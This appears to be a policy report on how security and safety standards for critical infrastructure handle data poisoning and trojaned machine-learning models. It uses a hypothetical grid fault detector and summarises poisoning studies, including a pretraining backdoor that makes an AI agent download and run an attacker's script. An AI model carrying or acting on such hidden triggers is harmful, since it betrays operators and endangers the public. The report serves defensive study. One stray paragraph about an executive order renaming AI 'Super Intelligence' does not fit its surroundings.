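# Standards and regulation for protecting machine-learning models in critical infrastructure from trojans and data poisoning

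## Background: models in infrastructure, the attacks, and how a rule becomes binding

Operators of power grids, water plants, hospitals and transport systems use machine-learning models to forecast demand, spot equipment about to fail and flag intruders on their networks. These models learn their behaviour from examples, which gives attackers an opening that ordinary software does not. Someone who tampers with the examples, or with the model before delivery, can give it behaviour that its owner neither asked for nor knows about. Regulators and standards bodies have written many security and safety rules for these industries, mostly with ordinary software and machinery in mind. These rules vary considerably in how well they deal with corrupted models.

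### How a model is made and used

A water company that wants early warning of pump failures might train a model on years of vibration, temperature and pressure readings, along with records of which pumps later broke down. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a long list of numbers, to make the total error between the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes as small as possible. The result is a file of numbers, with no line such as "if vibration passes this limit, raise an alarm". Unless the model is very simple, an engineer cannot read this file like program code to find out what the model will do in an unusual case.

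During inference, a finished model takes in new readings and produces an answer without changing its weights. As pumps age and the company changes its process, a model fitted to last year's plant slowly loses accuracy, which engineers call drift. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2e2025, notes that operators often retrain the detectors that watch industrial control systems for attacks. They use data from the running plant because the signals change over time. An attacker who can slip false readings into that data can try again to poison the model at every retraining.

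Many companies also start from a model that someone else trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data. They may never see most of the original training data.

### Where models sit in a plant

American law defines critical infrastructure by the damage its loss would do. The 2001 statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, nuclear facilities, healthcare and transport. EU Directive 2022/2557, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Critical infrastructure*, instead covers an asset or system that "is necessary for the provision of an essential service". One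 town's waterworks could meet the EU test without being vital to a nation. The definition matters because legislators attach duties to it, and a narrow list can leave out most of what people depend on. The US list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the country or a region, for example, had 1,404 entries in May 2021.

In a plant, operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. It includes industrial controllers, building management systems and fire control systems. Engineers commonly draw OT and the office network above it as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model, with sensors at the bottom. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, sorts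 established and potential uses of AI by these levels.

| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
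| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management; "historians", which store past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data to find threats |

Predictive models, such as those that predict pump failure, dominate levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which read and write text, mostly stay on levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The harm from a wrong output depends heavily on the level. At level 1, it can move equipment without human involvement. At level 2, the likely harm is an alarm that never sounds, and at level 3, a pump that the company replaces too early or too late. CISA and its partners note that vendors now build AI into some OT devices, for example to predict grid frequency, so an operator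 may also own a model without having sought one.

### Poisoning, trojans and evasion

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the model's life when they happen, by the attacker's aim (to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information), and by what the attacker controls and knows. The stage matters most for anyone writing rules. In the notation above, data poisoning changes some pairs of x and y before training, model poisoning changes w, and evasion changes only the x that arrives once the model is in use.

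Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker can add false examples, alter real ones, or flip labels, for example by marking failed pumps as healthy. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker cannot change the labels and corrupts only the readings, which is realistic when an outside service does the labelling. Availability poisoning makes the model so inaccurate overall that it is useless, targeted poisoning changes its answers for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning plants a trojan.

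Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard accuracy figures. The other two affect so few inputs that the figures can look normal, so a rule that requires only a performance test does little against them. The boundaries between the classes are not strict, though. Vassilev and colleagues classify as availability poisoning an attack that feeds false sensor signals into retraining, which leaves a plant's intrusion detector unable to detect real attacks.

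A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a trojaned pump model might report "healthy" whenever three sensors show a specific combination of values that the plant never produces by itself, and otherwise work as well as a clean model. According to the NIST glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to succeed, because a common one would spoil the results and make users suspicious. The glossary also allows "trojan" as a name for the trigger pattern, but it is clearer to use "trojan" for the behaviour and "trigger" for the input. An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning the training data, editing the model's weights directly or changing the training code. Control of the training code is a particular worry when a company hands its training to an outside firm.

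Evasion attacks alter a model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Researchers, for example, altered stop signs so that a vision model read them as speed limit signs. Checking the model's training records, comparing its file with the supplier's or reviewing changes to it would not reveal such an attack. Data poisoning and trojans alter the model itself, earlier and often while someone else controls it, so rules on suppliers, data and changes have a chance of catching them. Evasion therefore needs separate remedies, as do attacks that extract private data or insert instructions into a chatbot's prompt.

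Trojans somewhat blur the line between attacks on training and attacks on a model in use, because whoever plants a trojan must still get the trigger into the model's input later. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Rules that protect sensors and network traffic therefore offer some protection against trojans, even where their drafters never considered them.

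A trojan in a model also differs from malware in the model's file. Some file formats can hold program code alongside the weights, and that code runs when an engineer loads the file. If the code is malicious, it is ordinary malware. A scanner can look for it, and a company can avoid most of the problem by choosing a format that stores only numbers. Such a format doesn't keep out a trojan, because the trojan is in the weights, which are themselves numbers. When the trigger appears, the computer does its usual multiplications and additions and produces the answer the attacker wanted.

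Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but they say that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, have a similar limit. A matching hash proves that the operator received exactly the file the supplier released, but a model the supplier trained on poisoned data would also pass this check. The NIST text is imprecise in places, describing suppliers adding "malicious code" to a model, and a rule that used the same phrase could cover code in the file but not poisoned weights.

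### What gives a rule its force

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can punish a breach. But legislators seldom write technical detail. They tend to require "appropriate" measures and leave others to work out what those are. Some sectors have mandatory standards, which industry engineers draft and a regulator makes compulsory. The reliability standards for the North American electricity grid work this way, and a utility that breaches them can be fined. The EU relies a good deal on harmonised standards, which are voluntary. If a manufacturer follows one that has been cited in the Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to show conformity by other means.

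Buyers can impose requirements through contracts. A utility can refuse to buy a forecasting model unless the supplier provides a record of the training data, and a government can set the same condition for everything it purchases. This depends on the buyer having bargaining power and knowing what to ask for, and a small waterworks may have neither. A contract can also make an otherwise optional document binding. Federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems, but it is optional for a private water company until a customer writes it into an agreement.

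Guidance is not legally binding on its own. The NIST taxonomy states in a footnote that it does not have the force of law, and CISA and its partners end their document by stating that all actions under it are voluntary. This matters a lot in the United States, where private companies own much of the critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal initiatives there often depend on the owners' willingness to take part and pay the up-front cost. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security closed some of the channels that had been used for this cooperation since 2006.

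US federal agencies now use the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026, which keeps the existing statutory definition. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text.

Rules also differ in the kind of problem they address. Cybersecurity standards deal with deliberate attack and set out controls for an organisation to put in place, such as access restrictions or approval for changes. Functional-safety standards deal with the risk that a protection system, such as one that shuts down an overheating boiler, will fail to act when the plant needs it. Under the best known, IEC 61508, each protective function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The higher the level, the less often the function may fail.

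Trojans are hard for both security auditors and safety engineers to detect. A security auditor may find every password and firewall in order even though the model's weights were corrupted before delivery. A safety engineer estimates how often parts wear out and looks for unintentional design mistakes, but a trojan may never fail in testing and then fail every time the attacker supplies the trigger. A thousand hours of operation without a failure are therefore no evidence that the model is free of trojans. Current international AI standards may not fill this gap, since CISA and its partners judge them to be broadly geared to IT, with little oriented to OT.

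### Four grades of coverage

Even a firmly binding rule may not cover the attack. Four coverage grades describe how far a rule's text applies to it, separately from how binding the rule is. The examples are invented, and all concern the pump model.

| Coverage grade | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Not reached | A product standard limits the heat and damp that a pump controller must withstand. |
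| Reached by general wording | A regulation tells operators to protect the integrity of important software and data. |
| Named | A guide tells operators to consider data poisoning when they assess their risks. |
| Named with a checkable requirement | To guard against trojans, a purchase condition obliges the supplier to list the source of every training dataset and to test each version of the model by a stated method before installation. |

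A rule is checkable if two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. General wording invites the most dispute, because a lawyer can argue that "important data" obviously includes training data, while an operator who never considered training data can still pass the audit.

A high grade does not make a rule binding. CISA and its partners explicitly name data poisoning but do not require anyone to address it, while a statute with heavy fines may require only "appropriate" security. Even when compliance can be checked, the required test may not work. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem", and an inspector could correctly confirm that a supplier ran the prescribed trojan test on a model that still contains a trojan.

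## How a poisoned or trojaned model reaches an operator

An electricity utility buys a model that detects faults on its feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to streets and factories. The vendor started from a component that another organisation had trained, then trained the model on simulated faults and recordings from other customers. The vendor fine-tunes the model on the utility's measurements before delivery, and repeats this every year because the power network changes. The model takes voltages and currents as input and outputs either "no fault" or the type and location of a fault. This output goes to the control room, and on a few feeders it also opens a switch that cuts off the damaged section.

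Suppose this model contains a trojan. It reports faults correctly, except that when a trigger appears in the measurements, it reports "no fault" for a voltage drop on one particular feeder. The example is hypothetical, but researchers have built something similar in simulation. This report will call it the feeder model and use it as a test case for the rules.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

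Write f(x; w) for the answer that a model with weights w gives to the readings x, and y for the correct answer. Training on a corrupted dataset minimises this total:

```
  Σ loss( f(x; w), y )       over the clean examples
+ Σ loss( f(T(x); w), t )    over a small altered share
```

The loss measures how far an answer is from its label. T adds the trigger to a set of readings, and t is the answer the attacker wants, here "no fault". The training algorithm treats both lines alike and can usually reduce both at once, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in the clean examples, so learning the attacker's answer barely raises the loss on them. If the attack works, the finished model gives f(x; w) = y on nearly all ordinary readings and f(T(x); w) = t on nearly all triggered ones. The same formula with T left out describes poisoning without a trojan, in which the altered examples train the model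 to give wrong answers.

Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer, excluding inputs for which that answer is correct. Suppose the utility tests the feeder model on 2,000 trigger-free recordings, 100 of which show the targeted fault, and the model gets 96% right. If an attacker added the trigger to those 100 recordings, the model might miss 95 of them. The utility's test would not reveal this because it measures only clean accuracy.

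*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds a third measurement, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given a pattern that resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. A high score helps the attacker, because an engineer who guesses almost the right pattern may still see nothing unusual.

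### Public and purchased training data

The publisher or seller of a dataset holds the original and the vendor holds a copy, but the utility normally sees neither. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how heavily developers rely on a few shared datasets, such as ImageNet, which has 14 million hand-labelled images. The publisher or the vendor could catch crude tampering, such as a fighter jet labelled as a passenger jet, by checking a sample. Subtler changes are harder to catch. In one demonstration that the brief cites, researchers altered pictures of frogs almost invisibly and left every label correct, and the resulting model mistook aeroplanes for frogs.

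Large language models learn from text on the public web, which has no single owner who could check it. Souly and colleagues measured how much of that text an attacker would need to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

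Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, a rule that capped the share of unchecked data would protect less as datasets grew. Souly and colleagues also found that the number mattered, rather than the percentage, when they fine-tuned finished models on datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. However, the trojans in their pretrained models only caused gibberish or a change of language, and they did not test whether such trojans survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

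Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a request included a file path containing a certain company's name, the trojaned agent downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. This measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger every day, but it overstates the risk of any single encounter. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on an ordinary command-line test, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter versions scored 58.5% on general benchmarks before the agent training, compared with 58.3% for a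 clean model of the same size.

The success rate also depended heavily on the trigger. It was only 10.5% with a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, and far higher with the file path, which the victim's own computer supplied. NIST's taxonomy treats trojans as attacks that need control of the input at the time of use, but the file-path trigger did not need it. The equivalent in the feeder model would be a trigger that the network produces by itself, such as an unusual but legitimate arrangement of switches, and protecting the sensors would not help against it.

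### Pre-trained models from a repository

A repository hosts the model file, but the training data usually stays with whoever trained the model. According to Lohn, a publisher may release no data at all, or release a clean dataset after training the model on a different, poisoned one. A vendor who downloads the file would struggle to guess which pattern sets off the trojan. Lohn gives the example of a language model that judged reviews as positive or negative on command when they contained odd letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb". The model could keep this behaviour even after retraining on new data.

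Researchers have known about this route since at least 2017, when Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, a paper on weaknesses in the supply chain for machine-learning models. Its title has since become a nickname for poisoned pre-trained models. The early work dealt with images, and attacks on the kind of measurements utilities collect came later.

Grid models can also contain components that someone else trained. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) built a fault detector for an electricity network that used a ready-made text encoder from OpenAI to process fault descriptions. The encoder was not the source of their attack, but a vendor who builds the feeder model in the same way depends on training it did not supervise, and the utility may not know the component exists. The original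 trainer is best placed to notice a problem. The vendor can test for trojans, but the results are uncertain.

### The vendor's training process

A vendor that trains its own model holds the data, the code and every intermediate version of the model. An employee, an intruder or a contractor who labels the data could change any of them. The vendor's engineers might notice an unexplained change, but the utility receives only a finished file and perhaps a test report. Lohn describes a similar attack on ordinary software, in which attackers broke into Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and added a secret password to its code. The password looked like debugging text and went unnoticed for two years while customers kept installing the product. A few altered training examples among millions would probably be harder to spot.

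The published work closest to the feeder model is a May 2026 study by Jean and Kuniyilh, which assumes an attacker with this kind of access. They simulated voltage drops and overvoltages throughout the IEEE 123-bus system, a standard test model of a distribution network. They added a faint, machine-generated trigger to some of the "no fault" recordings and left the correct labels in place. The model learned to associate the trigger with "no fault", so it misclassified faults containing the trigger as normal operation. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unpoisoned model.

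Jean and Kuniyilh call the attack successful when 10% of the training examples are altered, and more successful at higher shares. Their evidence is a fall in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a detector misses events or raises false alarms. They do not report an attack success rate, so a utility cannot tell from their result how often a triggered fault would get through. Ten percent is also a lot of data to alter. Someone inside the vendor's training process could perhaps do it, but an outsider would find it hard. A vendor with a clean model for comparison might notice the three-point loss of accuracy, but a utility would have only the delivered model.

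A trojan in a forecasting model can do less noticeable damage. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in models that predict the output of solar panels and other small power sources. A scheduling program used these forecasts to run four simulated distribution networks. The attack concentrated forecast errors in the hours when they would do the most damage, so even a modest error could do a lot of harm. In the most complex of three scheduling tasks, decisions based on triggered forecasts were on average about 28% worse than the best possible, compared with 3% for a clean model. On one network, the trojaned model's mean squared error on clean inputs was 0.050, against 0.046 for the clean model. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did little better than guessing at finding the poisoned examples.

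In one simulated day, the triggered model overestimated solar output, so the batteries went into the evening without enough charge. The network had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt the charging of electric cars. The settings of the main voltage-control devices did not change. In that scheduling task, the average rate of voltages outside the permitted range rose only from 0.14% to 0.48%. In most of these simulations, the attack cost money without bringing the network down. The exception was a variant in which the utility could not limit car charging, and the program found no workable schedule.

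### The operator's sensor archive

The utility holds its own archive of past measurements, usually in the historian. Its engineers know the equipment and could notice a recording that makes no sense, but they may never look, because the archive is exported, automatically cleaned and labelled before anyone trains on it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for bad data to get in. Recordings from an attack can end up among the "normal" ones because somebody forgot a label or misjudged when the attack began, or an intruder or a faulty program can change the stored values.

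Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments. The detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything else. Ozbek and colleagues added attack recordings to the training data, which was supposed to be normal, in amounts equal to between 1% and 10% of it. At 1%, four of the five detectors with the best scores on clean data fell from F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.88 to between 0.31 and 0.44. Principal component analysis, a much simpler method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05 in any test. A utility that buys the detector with the best score on clean data may therefore get one of the most fragile. Ozbek and colleagues also added random noise to the stored values, which did little harm, but they tried only one strength of noise.

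This is poisoning without a trigger, so a test on correctly labelled attacks would expose it. Ozbek and colleagues deliberately kept their test set clean, but a utility would probably take its test set from the same archive as its training data, and the same labelling mistake could then spoil both. A few dozen recordings of the targeted fault, labelled as normal operation, might teach the feeder model to overlook that fault even without a trigger. The SWaT results make this plausible but do not prove it, since the feeder model learns from labelled faults, whereas the SWaT detectors learned only from normal operation.

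### Periodic retraining

An attacker who cannot get into the archive may still be able to tamper with a sensor, because pumping stations and substations are spread over a wide area and their instruments are less well protected than the controller that receives their readings. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) examines an attacker who falsifies a single sensor in a plant whose detector retrains on fresh data. As a precaution against bad data, the plant used only readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker therefore moved the false readings gradually towards the values needed for the real attack, such as a low level in a tank that is in fact full. After enough retraining, the detector accepted those values as normal.

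They tried seven tank attacks, modelled on incidents in the SWaT dataset, against four versions of the detector that examined shorter or longer stretches of data. The simpler of their two methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the more elaborate one in 20. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The alarm threshold was also rather loose. A stricter one made many of the attacks fail and would not have caused extra false alarms on normal data. Examining longer stretches of data also helped the defence.

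*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper on the same testbed, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The detector it tested strongly resisted poisoning and would not accept a large anomaly as normal without raising false alarms on good data. Together, the two papers suggest that the danger of retraining depends a good deal on the detector's settings, which operators can change.

The utility handles the data, but the staff who could notice poisoning may not be the ones who retrain the model. A technician at the tank can see that it is full, but the vendor's data scientist, who receives a year of readings in one file, sees a slow drift like that caused by aging equipment. According to Kravchik and colleagues, spare sensors offer limited protection because they often share a location and a supplier with the sensors they back up.

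### What laboratory settings leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave themselves access to the training data or the sensor. Getting that access is the hardest part of a real attack. They measured what an attacker could do with it, but not how likely anyone is to gain it at a vendor or a utility. Because the laboratory success rates are conditional on access, multiplying them by the number of utilities would not give a forecast of attacks.

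The test settings are also simpler than real infrastructure. The grid studies ran on simulated networks, and the water studies all used the same small plant. A real feeder has protective relays that trip on many faults regardless of the model's output, and customers report outages. In the grid experiments, the researchers wrote the trigger directly into the data. A real trigger might have to remain recognisable to the model after passing through a physical sensor, which adds noise and filtering.

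It is also unclear whether a trojan in the feeder model would survive the yearly retraining. When Souly and colleagues continued training language models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, also on language models, the trojan survived several stages of clean training. Neither Jean and Kuniyilh nor Chen and colleagues report a test of the most relevant case, in which a utility retrains the finished model on its own clean data.

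Some simplifications make the attacks look weaker than they could be. Ozbek and colleagues added attack recordings at random or by a crude measure of similarity, whereas a skilled attacker would tailor the selection to the detector. They also gave the defender the advantage of a clean test set, which many plants lack.

### The record of real incidents

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoned or trojaned model in a working power, water, hospital or transport system. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The study presents four cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large image collection; a Russian-linked network of websites whose content can end up in language models'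 training data; and a 2018 study of models that calculate doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The warfarin study comes closest to critical infrastructure, but no hospital was using the corrupted model.

Other warnings mix up attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, also call the risks "no longer theoretical", but their example is a spying campaign in which attackers manipulated Anthropic's Claude into breaking into other organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, from May 2026, describes a similar attack on a water utility near Monterrey in Mexico. The attackers used language models to plan the intrusion, write malicious scripts and list likely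 passwords for the control system, which they failed to enter. Neither case involved tampering with a model that the victim relied on.

Vectra AI, a security company, reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst and survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

The lack of publicly known attacks is reassuring only to the extent that attacks are likely to become public. If there had been k attacks, each with an independent chance d of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them would be (1 − d)^k. With ten attacks and d at 50%, that probability is about 0.1%, so hearing of none would be strong evidence that there had not been ten. With d at 5%, it is about 60%, so hearing of none would be very weak evidence. These values of d are made up, but the lower one seems more realistic for a well-made trojan.

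The lack of public reports is some evidence against frequent, crude poisoning, because widespread loss of accuracy would annoy operators, and some of them would investigate and talk about it. It is also consistent with attackers having easier options, such as the default passwords that the group in Mexico was trying.

If the feeder model missed one voltage drop, the utility's engineers would most likely attribute it to ordinary model error. Such errors are common. Even the untouched detector in the study by Jean and Kuniyilh was wrong 13% of the time. The engineers might add the missed fault to the next training set and close the ticket. Investigators could not later establish whether it had been an attack unless somebody had kept the original data and the earlier versions of the model.

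## General and industrial cybersecurity standards

IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops most of it jointly with the International Society of Automation (ISA). The series has more than a dozen parts, all voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them compulsory.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

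A utility that follows the series starts with a risk assessment under Part 3-2. Singapore is adopting this part unchanged, and *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2026) lists the steps. The utility defines the system under assessment, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk for each, sets a target security level for each, and documents the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, such as the controllers in one substation. A conduit is a set of communication links between zones.

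For the feeder model, the utility might put the substation controllers in one zone, the control room in a second and the historian in a third. Recordings go from the historian to the vendor through one conduit, and newly trained weights come back through another. The vendor trains the model on its own computers, outside the system that the utility assesses.

*Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), by the German engineering association VDMA, applies Part 3-2 to a typical plant. To stay short, the guide assesses only the equipment, but it notes that the standard also requires an assessment of the conduits. A utility that copied this shortcut would fail to assess the conduits, which are the route by which a corrupted model arrives.

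Security levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the attacker that the protection should withstand. The fullest public wording is in *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to Part 4-2, which covers individual components. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, wrote the amendment to align Part 4-2 with EU law, and it is not yet in force. For integrity, level 1 covers casual or accidental manipulation. Level 2 covers manipulation by someone with simple means and few resources, and level 3 by someone with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 adds extended resources and high motivation. These levels are unrelated to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

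The utility sets a target level for each zone, and suppliers state the level each component can support. Each zone and component has separate levels for seven areas, including system integrity, access and the restriction of data flows. If the utility sets a target of 3 for integrity, it needs components capable of level 3 or other measures to make up the difference.

### Duties of the owner, integrator and supplier

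Part 1-6, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), describes each party's responsibilities. The asset owner, here the utility, is accountable for the system's security throughout its life and decides how much risk to accept. An integration service provider designs and installs the system, a maintenance service provider maintains it, and the product supplier develops and supports the products in it.

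The series has separate parts for different roles. In Part 2-1, IEC (2024) sets out the owner's security programme. It accepts that control systems can run for more than twenty years and that most older ones can meet only some of the requirements. Part 2-4 covers service providers, Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development process, and Part 4-2 covers the product itself.

The division of duties is hard to apply when a model keeps learning. The feeder model's vendor is a product supplier, but its yearly retraining of the model also looks like maintenance. According to CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to Part 4-1, the development requirements apply to whoever develops and maintains the product, "but not to the integrator or product user". If the utility's own engineers took over the retraining, they would produce new weights but could argue that Part 4-1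 did not apply to them. The organisation that trained the vendor's starting component has no role of its own, and Part 4-1 covers its work only by requiring the vendor to deal with externally provided components.

### The ISO and NIST standards

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security as a whole. A company assesses its risks, selects controls, explains any it leaves out, and can hire an auditor to certify the result. ISO/IEC 27002 explains the controls (93 in the 2022 edition), and ISO/IEC 27019 adapts them for energy utilities. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 applies to the organisation, not to individual systems. The feeder model's vendor could therefore hold a certificate even if no auditor had ever looked at the model.

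NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements. A companion document selects some of them for low, moderate and high baselines, and an agency uses the baseline that matches the harm a breach could do. The 2023 edition of SP 800-82, NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) security, adapts these baselines to industrial plants, where a routine virus scan can disrupt operations if it slows a controller.

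All of these standards contain the same four families of control, under different names and numbers. In the table, CR stands for component requirement and CM for configuration management.

| Family | IEC 62443 | ISO/IEC 27002 | SP 800-53, with the lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Part 2-1, CM 1; Part 4-2, CR 7.8 | 5.9 | CM-8 (low) |
| Access control | Part 4-2, CR 1.1 and CR 2.1 | 5.15 and 8.3 | AC-3 (low) |
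| Malicious-code protection | Part 4-2, CR 3.2 | 8.7 | SI-3 (low) |
| Change and integrity control | Part 4-2, CR 3.4 and CR 3.10 | 8.32 | CM-3 and SI-7 (moderate) |

### Asset inventory

Part 2-1 requires the owner to keep an inventory of "hardware/software components and network communications" (IEC, 2024). Part 4-2 requires components to supply information for this inventory, such as an identifier, version number and serial number. In the draft amendment, the Part 4-2 requirement applies only at security level 2 and above.

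The utility would probably list the fault detector as one piece of software with a version number. That entry loosely covers the weights, since they are part of the product, but it doesn't cover the recordings used for training or show that the vendor started from someone else's model. The asset lists in VDMA's guide, which show how engineers tend to read the requirement, include the historian, workstations and controllers, but no model or training dataset. ISO/IEC 27002 is broader because it counts information as an asset, so an owner who thought of training data would have a clear reason to list it.

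*Cyber security of OT networks* (Kumar and Vardhan, 2025) describes a typical historian entry as a measured value with its time, unit, source instrument and a quality flag. An engineer could use these details to trace a strange reading to one sensor, but they would help less if an intruder had changed only the stored value.

CENELEC's draft also requires suppliers to scan a product's executable files for software components. The product passes only if its bill of materials, the list of its software parts, includes every component the scan finds, and if the supplier has dealt with any known vulnerabilities. The scan would find the library that runs the feeder model, but it would miss the trojan in the weights because they are not an executable file. Public vulnerability databases would have no entry for the trojan either.

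The feeder model passes. General wording in IEC 62443 reaches its weights, and the training data is not reached.

### Access control

Part 4-2 requires components to identify their users and limit what each one may do. The requirements become stricter at higher levels. At level 4, the draft adds dual approval, in which a second person must authorise an action, and the ability to trace an action to a particular person, program or device.

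These rules are worded generally enough to cover the historian, and they make it harder for an intruder to rewrite old recordings. From level 2, components must also verify where incoming information came from. This would hinder someone on the network who wanted to inject false readings or a trigger, but not someone who tampered with the sensor itself, as in the water-tank attacks that Kravchik and colleagues simulated, because the false reading would come from the right device.

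A separate requirement on input validation has a similar limit. Its examples include checks for out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data, but a trigger made of plausible voltages would pass all these checks.

Part 4-1 covers the vendor's training computers, since they are outside the utility's plant, and requires the vendor to secure its development environment. Strict access rules there would keep outsiders away from the training data, but an engineer or labelling contractor with permission to edit the data could poison it without breaking them. The scheme does not cover publishers of public datasets.

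If any of them did so, the utility could install the corrupted feeder model even with perfect access control, because the people installing it would have permission.

### Malicious-code protection

A component must be able to "prevent and detect any attempts to install or execute malicious code", alone or with outside help. The draft's examples include antivirus software, firewalls that inspect incoming packets, sandboxes, and hashes that reveal changes to program and data files.

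These measures are useful against ordinary malware in a model's file. The draft also has a requirement on mobile code, meaning code from outside that can run without explicit installation. One of its examples is the serialised Java object, which is stored data that can cause code to run when a program loads it. Some model formats carry the same risk, so a careful supplier could apply the requirement to them.

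Antivirus software, however, would not detect a trojan in the feeder model's weights, because the model's computations would look like ordinary arithmetic. This would be true even if an evaluator accepted that such weights count as malicious code. The draft's acceptance criterion is that mechanisms exist to detect and prevent the installation of malicious code. An evaluator could confirm that these mechanisms exist, and the feeder model would pass with its trojan intact.

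### Change and integrity control

This family of standards comes closest to addressing the problem. A component must be able to "perform checks on software, configuration and other information at rest", and to record and report the results. The supplier lists the files to check and explains why any others are left out. Model weights easily count as software or information, and recordings stored in the plant could too.

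From level 2, the component must also check authenticity, for example with a digital signature, and from level 3 it must automatically raise an alarm when it finds an attempted unauthorised change. A separate rule, also from level 2, requires a component to "validate the authenticity and integrity of any software update or upgrade" before installation, which would cover the new weights that the vendor sends each year.

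Write w₀ for the weights that the vendor released, w for the weights now in the plant and H for the hash function. The integrity check then comes down to one comparison:

```
pass if  H(w) = H(w₀)
```

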